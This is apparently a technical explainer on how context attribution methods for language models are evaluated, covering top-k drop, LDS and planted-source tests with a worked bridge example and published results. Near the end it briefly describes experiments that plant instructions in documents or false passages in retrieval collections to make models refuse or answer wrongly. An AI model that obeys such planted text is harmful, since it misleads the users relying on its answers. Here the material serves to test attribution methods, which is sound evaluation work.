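Comprehensiveness measures how much the classifier's confidence drops when the rationale is removed, so a high value is good. The top-k drop is the same calculation, but uses the log-probability of a written answer instead of the probability of a label. Sufficiency measures how much confidence drops when only the rationale is kept. A low value is good because the rationale alone preserved most of the confidence. DeYoung and colleagues built on earlier work for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and described how best to measure faithfulness as an open question.

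The two tests can rank methods differently. The table shows the results of both tests on the bridge example, computed from log-probabilities with ties broken at random. Higher is better in the two "removed" columns, and lower is better in the two "kept" columns.

| k | Top k removed, leave-one-out | Top k removed, Shapley | Only top k kept, leave-one-out | Only top k kept, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
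| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 2.77 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 2.77 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |

At $k=1$, leave-one-out wins when the evaluator removes the top source and loses when the evaluator keeps only that source. The designer sentence doesn't give the year, so keeping it alone lowers the probability of "1931" to 0.05, compared with 0.40 for a date sentence alone. Removal tests whether a source is *necessary* given the rest of the context, while keeping only that source tests whether it is *sufficient* on its own.

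*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* applies both tests to the accuracy of the model's answers. Its protocol measures accuracy under four conditions: the full context, no context, only the top $k$ sources, and everything except the top $k$. It then divides by the accuracy that the full context adds:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{top-}k\text{ only}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}$$

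$$\text{removal impact} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{top-}k\text{ removed}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}$$

The overall score is the geometric mean of utility and removal impact, so a method needs high values of both to score well. High utility with low removal impact means the remaining sources can supply the same information. The opposite pattern means the selected sources are needed but can't produce the answer by themselves.

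The bridge example shows both patterns at $k=1$, using the probability of "1931" as a proxy for accuracy. The Shapley value chooses the date sentence, which has a utility of 0.47 and a removal impact of 0, for an overall score of 0. The designer sentence has a utility of 0.01 and a removal impact of 0.53, for an overall score of 0.08. Neither method scores well, which seems right, since no single sentence is both necessary and sufficient for the answer.

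Measuring accuracy can lower a method's score for correctly explaining an error. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer because of one misleading source, and an attribution method correctly ranks that source first. Removing the source may make the answer right, so accuracy rises and the removal impact for that question is negative. The method would score well on the top-k drop, because the original wrong answer becomes less probable. Accuracy is still a reasonable measure for someone selecting useful evidence.

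Both tests also depend on how the model behaves with altered text, not just on how well the method ranks sources. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrates this with a procedure designed to raise the ERASER scores. On a dataset of medical trial reports, the procedure raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen rationales from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 score, a measure of predictive performance, stayed at 58.2. Evaluators of context attribution usually take the language model as given, so deliberate manipulation is a lesser worry. But the result is a good reason to compare the drops of two attribution methods only when both come from the same model.

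### The ContextCite experiment

In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the top-k drop to compare ContextCite with leave-one-out, averaged attention, gradients and text similarity. They took up to 1,000 random examples from each of three datasets (Hotpot QA, TyDi QA and CNN DailyMail) and had Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini write the answers. They measured the drop for each sentence of an answer at $k=1$, 3 and 5. ContextCite used 32, 64, 128 or 256 ablations per answer.

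They report that ContextCite matched or outperformed the other methods even with only 32 ablations, and that more ablations could improve it further. At $k=1$ it can at best match leave-one-out, so any advantage over that method must come from $k=3$ and $k=5$. One would expect an advantage there, because ContextCite measures the effect of removing many sources at once.

In this experiment, averaged attention nearly matched ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. An evaluator who tested only Llama might have concluded that attention was a good substitute that needed far less compute. Results from one model evidently don't carry over to another, at least for methods that use the model's internal signals. Cohen-Wang and colleagues later added Mistral-7B and a smaller test on Llama-3-70B, and ContextCite again scored highest.

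The paper presents these results as bar charts without a table of values, so small differences are hard to judge. The unit is also uncertain. The formula sums over the tokens of a statement, but the charts probably show averages per token. In the NeurIPS version, the axes end at 0.8 for Hotpot QA and 1.75 for CNN DailyMail with Llama-3-8B. Those would be very small totals for whole sentences of a news summary, given that a single source had an attribution score of 34.3 in one such summary.

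### The bandit experiment

Pan and colleagues asked how well methods do when they can run the model only a few dozen times per answer. Their method, CAMAB, treats the choice of ablations as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler with a limited number of coins must decide which slot machines to try. Like ContextCite, CAMAB fits a linear formula with one weight per source, but it uses the results so far to choose the next subset instead of drawing subsets at random. In each round, it draws a plausible set of weights from its current estimate, keeps the sources whose drawn weights are positive, runs the model on them, and updates the estimate. Sources that already look important are therefore included in more of the runs.

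The table shows the drops for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over each answer's tokens, with 40 runs per answer. The random baseline removes sentences without regard to the answer.

| Dataset | k | CAMAB | SHAP | ContextCite | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotpot QA | 1 | 0.521 | 0.475 | 0.429 | 0.024 |
| Hotpot QA | 3 | 0.676 | 0.614 | 0.591 | 0.062 |
| CNN DailyMail | 1 | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.358 | 0.073 |
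| CNN DailyMail | 3 | 0.840 | 0.843 | 0.801 | 0.224 |
| TyDi QA | 1 | 0.596 | 0.596 | 0.429 | 0.069 |
| TyDi QA | 3 | 0.813 | 0.803 | 0.579 | 0.240 |

All three methods perform far better than random. CAMAB has a clear lead on Hotpot QA, but its results on CNN DailyMail and TyDi QA are nearly the same as SHAP's, and Pan and colleagues give no error margins, so readers can't reliably rank methods that are 0.002 or 0.003 apart. They suggest that news articles make the task easier because the key information sits in predictable places. They give the number of examples as 10,000 per dataset in the main text but as 1,000 from each validation set in the appendix. The smaller figure is more likely, since the Hotpot QA validation set has only 7,410 questions.

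The lead on Hotpot QA also depends on the number of runs:

| Runs per answer | CAMAB, k = 1 | SHAP, k = 1 | CAMAB, k = 3 | SHAP, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.501 | 0.265 | 0.617 | 0.362 |
| 40 | 0.521 | 0.475 | 0.676 | 0.614 |
| 60 | 0.526 | 0.509 | 0.691 | 0.666 |
| 100 | 0.526 | 0.520 | 0.693 | 0.704 |

With 20 runs, CAMAB is far ahead. With 100, SHAP passes it at $k=3$ and at $k=5$ (0.747 against 0.730 for the latter). These results support the claim that CAMAB needs fewer runs, but not that it finds better sources when runs are plentiful. Pan and colleagues warn that it can settle on a poor solution if it stops exploring too early.

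The evaluation lacks a comparison with exact leave-one-out, which would have shown the highest possible drop at $k=1$. On an average Hotpot QA context, leave-one-out would take about as many runs as the 40 that each method received. CAMAB's drop stays at 0.526 between 60 and 100 runs, so it may have almost reached the maximum, but only the leave-one-out figure could confirm this.

ContextCite's position is harder to interpret. In Pan and colleagues' results with 40 runs, SHAP beats ContextCite on every dataset at every $k$, for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found the opposite when they compared ContextCite with Kernel SHAP, the variant Pan and colleagues used. Removing the sources ContextCite ranked highest caused larger drops, particularly when there were few ablations.

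Differences in set-up may explain part of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues fitted CAMAB and SHAP to the average log-probability per token, which the test also measures, whereas ContextCite fits a logit. They also ran ContextCite on their own server and the other methods through commercial services. The disagreement leaves both orderings uncertain.

### What the drop leaves out

The top-k drop uses the scores only to decide which $k$ sources to remove, so the scores can be wrong in other ways without affecting the result. In the bridge example at $k=3$, any method that ranks s1, s2 and s3 highest gets a drop of 3.00, whatever their order and whether it scores them 1.23, 1.23 and 0.54 or 500, 2 and 1. A good top-k drop is therefore not evidence that a passage with twice the score of another mattered twice as much.

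The test also doesn't show which of the removed sources caused the drop. At $k=2$, leave-one-out scores 0.69 whether the irrelevant flood sentence or a date sentence is removed with s3. A useless source in the top $k$ lowers a method's score only if a better one could have taken its place. Sources below the cut-off don't affect the result, including any with negative scores, meaning that they made the answer less probable, so a method could get all of these sources wrong and still achieve the maximum drop.

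Averaging over several values of $k$ recovers some information about the order. DeYoung and colleagues did this for ERASER by removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens and averaging the results, a measure they call the area over the perturbation curve. For the bridge, averaging the drops at $k=1$, 2 and 3 gives 0.95 for leave-one-out and 1.92 for the Shapley value. But an average can hide a reversal like the one between $k=1$ and $k=2$, so it's better to report the drop at each $k$ as well.

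### Choosing k and the baselines

A sensible $k$ depends on how many sources a typical statement draws on. Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimated this by counting a source as relevant if removing it alone changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. In 95% of cases, there were at most 11 such sources for CNN DailyMail and at most 6 for Natural Questions, a set of questions typed into Google and paired with Wikipedia articles. By this count, $k=5$ is enough for most answers to questions but may be too small for some summaries. But the count misses sources that back each other up, so in the bridge context it would include only the designer sentence.

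Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern. On Hotpot QA, removing CAMAB's top sentence alone produces 77% of the drop at $k=3$, compared with 48% on CNN DailyMail. A test at $k=1$ would therefore miss much of what a method had found for the CNN DailyMail summaries.

Removing five sentences takes away about 15% of an average CNN DailyMail article but only 3% of an average TyDi QA article, so removing a percentage of the context makes datasets of different lengths easier to compare. A fixed number better suits a user who will read only the top three passages. For their single-cut-off scores, DeYoung and colleagues set $k$ to the average length of the rationales people had marked in each dataset. This ties the test to how much text people consider enough, which may differ from how much the model used.

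The drop after removing the top-ranked sources means little unless it is compared with a random baseline, averaged over repeated draws (DeYoung and colleagues used ten). In their results, attention weights had similar comprehensiveness, which measures this drop, on film reviews (0.129) and on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs (0.105). But random scores achieved 0.058 on the reviews and 0.081 on e-SNLI, so attention scored more than twice the chance level on the reviews and only about 1.3 times the chance level on e-SNLI. On sufficiency, where lower is better, attention did worse than chance on e-SNLI (0.583 against 0.487).

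Three other measurements help interpret the results. Exact leave-one-out gives the largest possible drop at $k=1$, and if it takes too many runs for the whole dataset, a sample of shorter contexts would be enough. The drop after removing the entire context shows the context's total effect. In the bridge example it is 3.00, and the Shapley value's top two sources account for 92% of it. This total isn't a strict upper limit, because some sources may have been lowering the answer's probability. For news summaries, always removing the first $k$ sentences would show how much of a method's success comes from favoring the start of the article, where journalists put the main facts.

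## Predicting the effect of random removals

The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) measures how well the attribution scores predict the answer's probability when a random part of the context is missing. Unlike the top-k drop, it uses every score, including low ones.

The evaluator starts by drawing $m$ random subsets of the sources. For each subset, the model receives only the sources in it, and the evaluator records the probability of the original answer. The attribution method's prediction for that subset is the sum of the scores of the sources kept. The evaluator then ranks the subsets by measured probability, ranks them again by prediction, and calculates how closely the two rankings agree. Let $v_{ji}$ be 1 if subset $j$ keeps source $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, let $\tau_i$ be the score of source $i$, and let $f_j$ be the measured probability for subset $j$. Then

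$$g_j = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \tau_i v_{ji}, \qquad \text{LDS} = \rho\bigl((f_1, \dots, f_m),\,(g_1, \dots, g_m)\bigr)$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks. It is 1 when the two orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Using ranks lets evaluators compare methods whose scores have different units, such as attention weights and log-probabilities. They can also record the outcome as a probability, a log-probability or a logit without changing the result, because all three put the subsets in the same order. The measured probabilities don't depend on the attribution method, so one set of runs can test any number of methods, whereas the top-k drop needs new runs for each.

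### LDS on the bridge example

Four sources have only 16 subsets, so we can use all of them instead of drawing some at random. The flood sentence, s4, changes neither the probabilities nor the predictions, so each row of the table stands for two subsets, one with s4 and one without. Tied subsets share the average of the ranks they occupy. For example, the two subsets with a probability of 0.04 occupy ranks 1 and 2, so each gets rank 1.5.

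| Sources kept (with or without s4) | Probability | Rank | Leave-one-out sum | Rank | Shapley sum | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.04 | 1.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| s3 | 0.05 | 3.5 | 0.69 | 12.5 | 0.54 | 3.5 |
| s1 | 0.40 | 7.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 1.23 | 6.5 |
| s2 | 0.40 | 7.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 1.23 | 6.5 |
| s1, s2 | 0.40 | 7.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.46 | 13.5 |
| s1, s3 | 0.80 | 13.5 | 0.69 | 12.5 | 1.77 | 10.5 |
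| s2, s3 | 0.80 | 13.5 | 0.69 | 12.5 | 1.77 | 10.5 |
| s1, s2, s3 | 0.80 | 13.5 | 0.69 | 12.5 | 3.00 | 15.5 |

The average rank is 8.5 in every ranking. To get the correlation, we take each subset's distance from 8.5 in the two rankings, multiply the two distances, and add up the products over all 16 subsets. We then divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared distances:

$$\text{LDS}_{\text{leave-one-out}} = \frac{160}{\sqrt{304 \times 256}} = 0.57, \qquad \text{LDS}_{\text{Shapley}} = \frac{256}{\sqrt{304 \times 328}} = 0.81$$

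Leave-one-out can make only two predictions, depending on whether the designer sentence, s3, is present. It therefore predicts the same outcome for the two date sentences together (0.40) as for no sources at all (0.04), and it ranks the designer sentence alone (0.05) as high as the full context. The Shapley value's main error also involves the two date sentences. Once one of them is in the context, the other adds nothing, but its score still adds 1.23 to the prediction. The method therefore ranks the pair above a date sentence combined with the designer sentence, even though that combination makes "1931" twice as likely as the pair does.

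No set of scores could reach an LDS of 1 in this example. The predictions would have to be the same for s1 alone, s2 alone and both together, which is possible only if both scores are zero. But then the prediction for s1 alone would be the same as for no sources. Giving s1, s2 and s3 the same score yields an LDS of 0.87, and Shapley values computed from plain probabilities yield 0.86. Both are better than the original Shapley value's LDS. Using plain probabilities doesn't change the measured ranks, but it changes the scores and therefore the predictions.

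### From training examples to parts of a prompt

The idea behind LDS comes from research on tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) asked whether one could predict an image classifier's output on a particular photograph from only the list of training examples it had seen. For CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs with 50,000 training images, they trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the images. For each network, they recorded how much higher the photograph's correct label scored than its closest rival. They then fitted a linear formula with one weight per training image, using the same kind of penalty as ContextCite to push most weights to zero. On new random subsets, the correlation between predicted and measured outcomes was above 0.99.

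In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) turned this into a test for any attribution method. They objected that judging the top-ranked training examples by eye is subjective, and that computing true leave-one-out or Shapley values for comparison can take too much computation to be practical. They added up the scores because the vast majority of attribution methods already treat a group's importance as the sum of its members' importance. Shapley values and datamodels do so explicitly, and gradient-based methods do so implicitly. They drew 100 random halves of the training set. Because two networks trained on the same data can behave quite differently, they trained five on each half and averaged the outcomes before ranking the subsets.

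Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied LDS to prompts by removing sources instead of training examples and running the model instead of retraining it, which takes far less compute. The five repeats are also unnecessary, because the evaluator can read the probability of a fixed answer directly from the model. They report that ContextCite had a high LDS on every dataset and model they tried, and beat the other methods with as few as 32 ablations.

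Another difference is that context attribution concerns one particular model, whereas a datamodel, as Ilyas and colleagues stress, describes all the networks that a training procedure might produce. A prompt also has dozens or hundreds of sources, rather than the tens of thousands in a training set, so a single sentence can determine the answer, while a single training photograph rarely determines a model's output.

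Park and colleagues call datamodels an "oracle" of sorts for LDS, because they are fitted to the same outcomes that the test measures. Other scores can still have a higher LDS, as the bridge example shows. An ordinary least-squares fit to the logits of all 16 subsets gives weights of 1.78 for each date sentence, 1.40 for the designer sentence and 0 for the flood sentence. Its LDS is 0.81, below the 0.87 for three equal scores. The fit minimizes squared errors in the logit, which doesn't necessarily produce the best ranking.

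### How much to remove

Which method has the highest LDS can depend on how many sources are removed. The table shows the LDS for the bridge example when every subset is missing the same number of sources.

| Sources removed | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1.00 | −0.27 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 3 of 4 | −0.27 | 1.00 |

Leave-one-out predicts the order perfectly when only one source is missing, because its scores are the effects of those removals. When only one source remains, it does worse than chance, while the Shapley value predicts the order perfectly. The LDS values of 0.57 and 0.81 over all 16 subsets combine these cases, and a single published LDS may also combine cases where a method predicts well with cases where it predicts poorly.

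In longer contexts, a test that removes half the sources barely measures the effect of small changes to the full context. If each of 42 sentences has an even chance of staying, as in ContextCite's ablations, most subsets keep between 15 and 27 of them. Only about one subset in 4.5 million is missing five sentences or fewer. LDS and the top-5 drop therefore measure the model's behaviour on almost entirely different inputs, so they may well favour different methods.

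Some attribution methods deliberately give more weight to inputs close to the original. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that LIME, an older method for explaining classifiers, fits a linear formula that gives more weight to ablations that resemble the full input. Kernel SHAP gives extra weight to subsets that keep nearly everything or nearly nothing. For 42 sources, the subsets missing a single source get about eleven times as much total weight as those missing exactly half. A test with half the sources missing therefore mostly uses inputs to which these methods give less weight. ContextCite weights all subsets equally, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues defend by noting that the resulting formula is often accurate in practice.

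Some evidence from training data suggests that scores learned from random subsets also work for small, targeted removals. Ilyas and colleagues used such scores to choose which training images to remove for a particular test image. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 training images chosen this way (0.4% of the total) made the classifier wrong. But they fitted datamodels with several subset sizes, from 10% to 75% of the data, because the most useful size varied with the purpose. An evaluator of context attribution could similarly report LDS with 10%, 50% and 90% of the sources removed.

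Whether all subsets have the same size also matters. In Park and colleagues' version, they do, so adding 5 to every score raises every prediction by the same amount and leaves the LDS unchanged. The test therefore can't detect a method that gives irrelevant sources a score of 5 instead of 0. When each source has an independent chance of staying, the sizes vary, and the added constant wrongly raises predictions more for subsets that keep more sources.

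### Sampling error, ties and averaging

With few subsets, LDS can be well above or below its true value by chance. If scores are unrelated to the outcomes, their correlation over $m$ subsets has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m-1}$. This is 0.33 for 10 subsets, 0.18 for 32 and 0.10 for 100. Park and colleagues suggest that 100 to 500 trained models are enough in practice if the evaluator averages over enough test examples.

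Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose that ContextCite users could set aside a few ablations and compute the LDS on them to decide whether to trust the scores for one answer. This is a sensible check, but with ten ablations even useless scores would often have an LDS of 0.3 or more. A user would need perhaps a hundred, which is more than the 32 that ContextCite needs to compute the scores. They also have to be different from those 32, because a formula with dozens of weights can fit the outcomes it was built from without predicting others.

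Averaging over many answers reduces the error, but less so when the answers share the same random subsets. Park and colleagues used the same 500 networks for all 2,000 test examples, so an unlucky draw of subsets could affect the whole average. They therefore computed confidence intervals by resampling the subsets. With prompts, each context needs its own subsets, so errors from different contexts tend to cancel. But sentences of the same answer usually share their ablations, so they shouldn't count as independent observations.

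Ties are common because ContextCite gives most sources a score of zero, and subsets that differ only in those sources get identical predictions. These ties limit the LDS a method can reach. Suppose a method gives one source a positive score and every other source zero, and each source has an even chance of staying. The predictions then take only two values, each shared by about half the subsets. If the measured probabilities are all different, the LDS can't exceed about 0.87, even if every subset with the higher prediction has a higher measured probability than every subset with the lower one.

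If a method scores every source zero, all its predictions tie and the correlation is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. But all-zero scores are correct when the model answered from memory and ignored the context. The evaluator has to decide whether to leave out such answers or count their correlation as 0, and should report the choice. Counting it as 0 penalizes a method even when its all-zero scores are correct, but leaving the answers out could favour a method that gives all-zero scores to difficult answers.

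Averaging LDS over statements gives each statement the same weight, however much it depends on the context. The answer about the politician's party, for example, hardly depended on any single source, but it would count as much as a summary sentence that depended heavily on one. For such answers, the ranking of subsets may reflect tiny fluctuations in probability. One remedy is to report a separate average for statements whose probability falls substantially when the whole context is removed.

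### One or two strong sources

A method can achieve a high LDS by finding only one or two important sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate ContextCite with a question about the weather in Antarctica and a context of 98 sentences. When they plotted the predicted outcomes of random ablations against the measured ones, the points formed four clusters because two sentences mattered much more than the rest. The clusters were the ablations that kept both sentences, only the first, only the second, or neither. Removing both changed the logit by about the sum of their separate effects, so a linear formula fitted well.

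Suppose that, in a case like this, the four clusters are equally large and their measured probabilities don't overlap. A method that puts the clusters in the right order and scores the other 96 sentences zero gets an LDS of about 0.97. If it gives those sentences small random scores that only shuffle the subsets within each cluster, it still gets about 0.94. Even if it ranks the subsets within every cluster in reverse order, it gets 0.88. A method can therefore get an LDS of 0.9 without any information about 96 of the 98 sentences.

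This may be acceptable to someone who only wants to find the main sources. But anyone who wants to know whether the lower scores are informative could compute the LDS separately within each cluster, keeping the two strong sentences fixed and varying the rest. It would also be useful to compare the method with a version that keeps its top two scores and sets the others to zero. If the LDS hardly falls, we have learned little from the test about the other scores.

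Many small errors can also give a method a low LDS even when it finds the right sources. Suppose two of 98 sources have equal effects and the rest have none, and a method scores those two at 1 and the rest at 0.1. The correlation between its predictions and the outcomes would be about 0.82. If it scored the rest at 0.3, the correlation would fall to about 0.43. (These are ordinary correlations, but rank correlations should be similar.) In both cases, the method ranks the two important sources at the top and would get the largest possible top-2 drop. Averaged attention and gradient methods are vulnerable to these small errors because their scores are never negative, so irrelevant sources usually score above zero.

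### Effect sizes and interactions

A method can predict the order of the outcomes well and still be wrong about the size of the effects. In the bridge example, scores of 100 for each date sentence and 1 for the designer sentence put the subsets in the same order as the Shapley values do, so they also get 0.81. A user who took these scores literally would conclude that the designer sentence was almost irrelevant, although removing it halves the probability of the answer.

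Research on TRAK, the attribution method that Park and colleagues introduced along with LDS, shows that this distinction matters in practice. TRAK estimates the influence of training examples by replacing the network with a linear approximation. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that this approximation introduces substantial error, but that the scores still separate highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. A rank-based test could easily miss much of such an error. The formal results cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, so they may not carry over to large networks.

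An evaluator can test effect sizes by measuring the prediction error. When choosing how to fit ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the root mean squared error of two fitting procedures on ablations that neither had used. This works for methods that predict a logit. For attention weights and text similarities, an evaluator would first need data to convert the scores to the same unit.

LDS also can't measure how well a method captures interactions between sources, because it reduces every method to a sum of separate scores. If a method correctly reported that the two date sentences are interchangeable and that the designer sentence is useful mainly alongside one of them, the evaluator would have to discard this information before computing the LDS. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect linear formulas to fail when many sources contain the same information, but the test may not reveal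 this failure because random subsets rarely remove every copy. A low LDS may therefore result from poor scores or from model behaviour that can't be described with one score per source. Fitting a linear formula to many ablations and testing it on new ones would help distinguish these causes, since a poor result would point to the second.

### Criticism from training-data attribution

In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark of methods for tracing language models' behaviour to their training data, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) object that LDS requires retraining a model hundreds of times, which is infeasible for large language models. They also argue that tests based on removing data don't fully measure how useful an attribution method is in a particular application. Their benchmark instead tests whether attribution scores help with selecting training data, filtering out toxic examples and finding the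 training examples behind a factual claim.

The objection about retraining mostly doesn't apply to prompts. Testing 100 subsets for each of 400 contexts, for example, takes 40,000 runs of the model and no training. The objection about usefulness still applies, because accurately predicting the effect of removing half the context doesn't show that the scores help anyone find an error.

Park and colleagues cautioned that the results of tests based on applications may depend so much on the details of the task that comparisons between settings become difficult. The findings of Jiao and colleagues partly support this. No method was best at every task, results were sometimes sensitive to how the task was designed, and simple alternatives that don't attribute anything, such as asking a language model to classify the examples, sometimes matched or beat the attribution methods. That last result is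 also a good argument for such tests, because measuring LDS would not have revealed that attribution was unnecessary for the task. It seems best to use both, LDS to check whether the scores describe the model and an application to check whether the description is useful.

### The AT2 evaluation

In 2025, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used LDS and the top-5 drop to evaluate AT2, which learns how much weight to give each attention head. They compared it with averaged attention, gradients, and ContextCite's procedure using 32, 64, 128 or 256 ablations per answer. The tests used 400 validation examples from each of CNN DailyMail, Hotpot QA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, whose questions are Bing searches. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini wrote the answers. Each sentence of an answer was a separate target statement, and the sources were sentences in one set of tests and single tokens in another.

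They repeated the tests with a reasoning model's thoughts as sources. The model was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and the two datasets were DROP and Global Opinions QA, which contains opinion questions about world issues.

AT2's training has the same aim as the LDS test, except that it uses ordinary correlation instead of rank correlation. It starts from equal weights for all heads, which is the same as averaged attention, and adjusts them to raise the correlation between summed scores and the logits measured under random ablations. This gives AT2 an advantage over methods that use no ablations. To check whether the learned weights depend on the type of task, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained one version on examples from the dataset being tested and another on general instructions.

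AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients on both measures. It performed about as well as ContextCite's procedure did with many ablations, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. The two versions of AT2 had similar results, which suggests that it had learned something general about the model's attention heads. The weights also transferred to sentences, although they were trained only on tokens.

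The comparison probably puts ContextCite's procedure at a greater disadvantage when the sources are tokens. In the ContextCite paper, Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the number of ablations needed grows like $k \log d$, where $k$ is the number of sources that matter and $d$ is the total number. Splitting sentences into tokens increases $d$, which has only a small effect, but it can greatly increase $k$. AT2 avoids this problem because it learns one weight per attention head instead of one per source.

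The AT2 paper also includes an application of the kind that Jiao and colleagues recommend. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used whole passages as sources, kept only the highest-scored ones for each of 4,000 Hotpot QA questions, and had the model answer again. AT2's selections improved the answers more than selections by averaged attention or by ContextCite's procedure with 32 ablations. This shows that the scores are useful for finding relevant passages, but a search program without access to the model's internals might also find them well, and the comparison doesn't include one.

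Neither LDS nor the top-5 drop isolates one limitation of AT2. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out, attention helps the model compute probabilities for all possible next words, including those it doesn't write. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it will probably attend to sources relevant to both. When it then writes "cat", AT2 may also give a high score to a source that favoured "dog", although removing that source would make "cat" more likely.

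## Planting a source that is known to matter

The top-k drop and the LDS both compare an attribution method with the measured effects of removing text, so the evaluator doesn't know beforehand which source should come first. The evaluator can know this by inserting a *planted source*, a text that should determine the answer. After checking that it did, the evaluator runs the attribution method and sees whether it ranks the planted source near the top.

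The usual measures are precision and recall. If $\Gamma$ is the set of planted sources and $T_k$ is again the set of the $k$ highest-scored sources, then

$$\text{precision@}k = \frac{|T_k \cap \Gamma|}{k}, \qquad \text{recall@}k = \frac{|T_k \cap \Gamma|}{|\Gamma|}$$

Precision is the share of the top $k$ sources that the evaluator planted, and recall is the share of planted sources that appear in the top $k$.

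### Two planted sentences in the bridge context

Suppose we add two invented sentences to the four sources about the Eastgate bridge:

- p1: "The keeper of the Eastgate bridge is Tomas Reel"
- p2: "Tomas Reel owns a tame heron"

The question is now "What animal does the keeper of the Eastgate bridge own?", and the model answers "heron". As before, we stipulate the probabilities. The original four sources do not affect them.

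| Planted sentences present | Probability of "heron" |
|---|---|
| p1 and p2 | 0.90 |
| p2 only | 0.30 |
| p1 only | 0.01 |
| neither | 0.01 |

Leave-one-out gives p2 a score of $\ln(0.90/0.01) = 4.50$, p1 a score of $\ln(0.90/0.30) = 1.10$, and the other sources zero. It therefore ranks both planted sentences at the top. Unlike the two date sentences in the original example, p1 and p2 have no substitutes.

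*Single text contribution* scores each source by the probability of the answer when that source is the entire context. Here p2 scores 0.30 and the other five sources tie at 0.01, including p1, which helps only when p2 is also present. The table gives the average result when this tie is broken at random.

| k | Precision, leave-one-out | Recall, leave-one-out | Precision, single text | Recall, single text |
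|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The test doesn't distinguish the two methods at $k=1$. Recall can't exceed 0.50 there, because only one of the two planted sentences can be ranked first. At $k=3$, leave-one-out has a precision of only 0.67 even though it makes no mistake, because there are only two planted sentences. A random ranking would have a precision of 0.33 on average at every $k$. Published figures are hard to interpret without these upper limits and the chance level.

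### Checking that the plant caused the answer

Inserting a text doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. The evaluator has to run the model with and without the inserted text, and keep the example only if the answer appears in the first run but not the second. If the answer is missing from the first run, there is no answer to attribute. If it also appears in the second, the model may have taken it from somewhere else, and a method that ranks another source first may be right.

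If the planted source has several parts, each part needs a further run in which it alone is removed. If we had also planted a sentence giving the keeper's age, the set as a whole would still pass the check, even though that sentence contributes nothing to "heron". Removing p1 alone lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.30, so p1 belongs in $\Gamma$.

Without the second run, a correct attribution can be counted as an error, as an example from the ContextCite experiments shows. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted text into Wikipedia articles to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarize them. For an article about Tupper Lake in New York, ContextCite gave its highest score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester's suicide instead of the inserted text. They list this as a failure of the method, but the model also refused when the inserted text was removed, so ContextCite was probably right and the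 label was wrong.

Wang and colleagues report how often a model gave the wrong answer that the planted texts were meant to produce. They measured this with no planted texts, with three, and after removing the five sources that TracLLM ranked highest. In the first three datasets, they planted instructions in long documents. In the last three, they planted false passages in a collection that a retrieval system searches.

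| Dataset | Without plant | With plants | After removing top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| QMSum | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Natural Questions | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Hotpot QA | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| MS MARCO | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.16 |

For the long documents, the wrong answer never appeared without the plant. For Hotpot QA, it appeared 17% of the time without the plant and 68% of the time with it, so up to a quarter of the apparent successes may not have needed the plant. These averages don't show which questions are affected, so it would be safer to test each question without the plant and drop those that still produce the wrong answer.

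The last column combines the planted-source test with a removal test. In five of the six datasets, removing TracLLM's top five sources brought the wrong answer's rate back to within 0.03 of what it was without the planted text. On MS MARCO, a gap of 0.07 remained, so TracLLM probably missed some of the false passages that mattered.

### Why gold sources are a different kind of label

Datasets such as Hotpot QA come with *gold sources*, which their creators marked as correct. Each Hotpot QA question also comes with distractor documents that aren't needed for the answer. The gold sources show which facts a reader needs, but not which ones a particular model used, since nobody ran that model with and without them to create the labels.

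For the original bridge question, the gold sources would be the designer sentence and at least one date sentence. If a model had learned during training that Ada Holt's bridge opened in 1931, the gold sources would stay the same, but removing them might not affect the answer. An attribution method that gave them low scores would then be right about the model but still do badly on the test.

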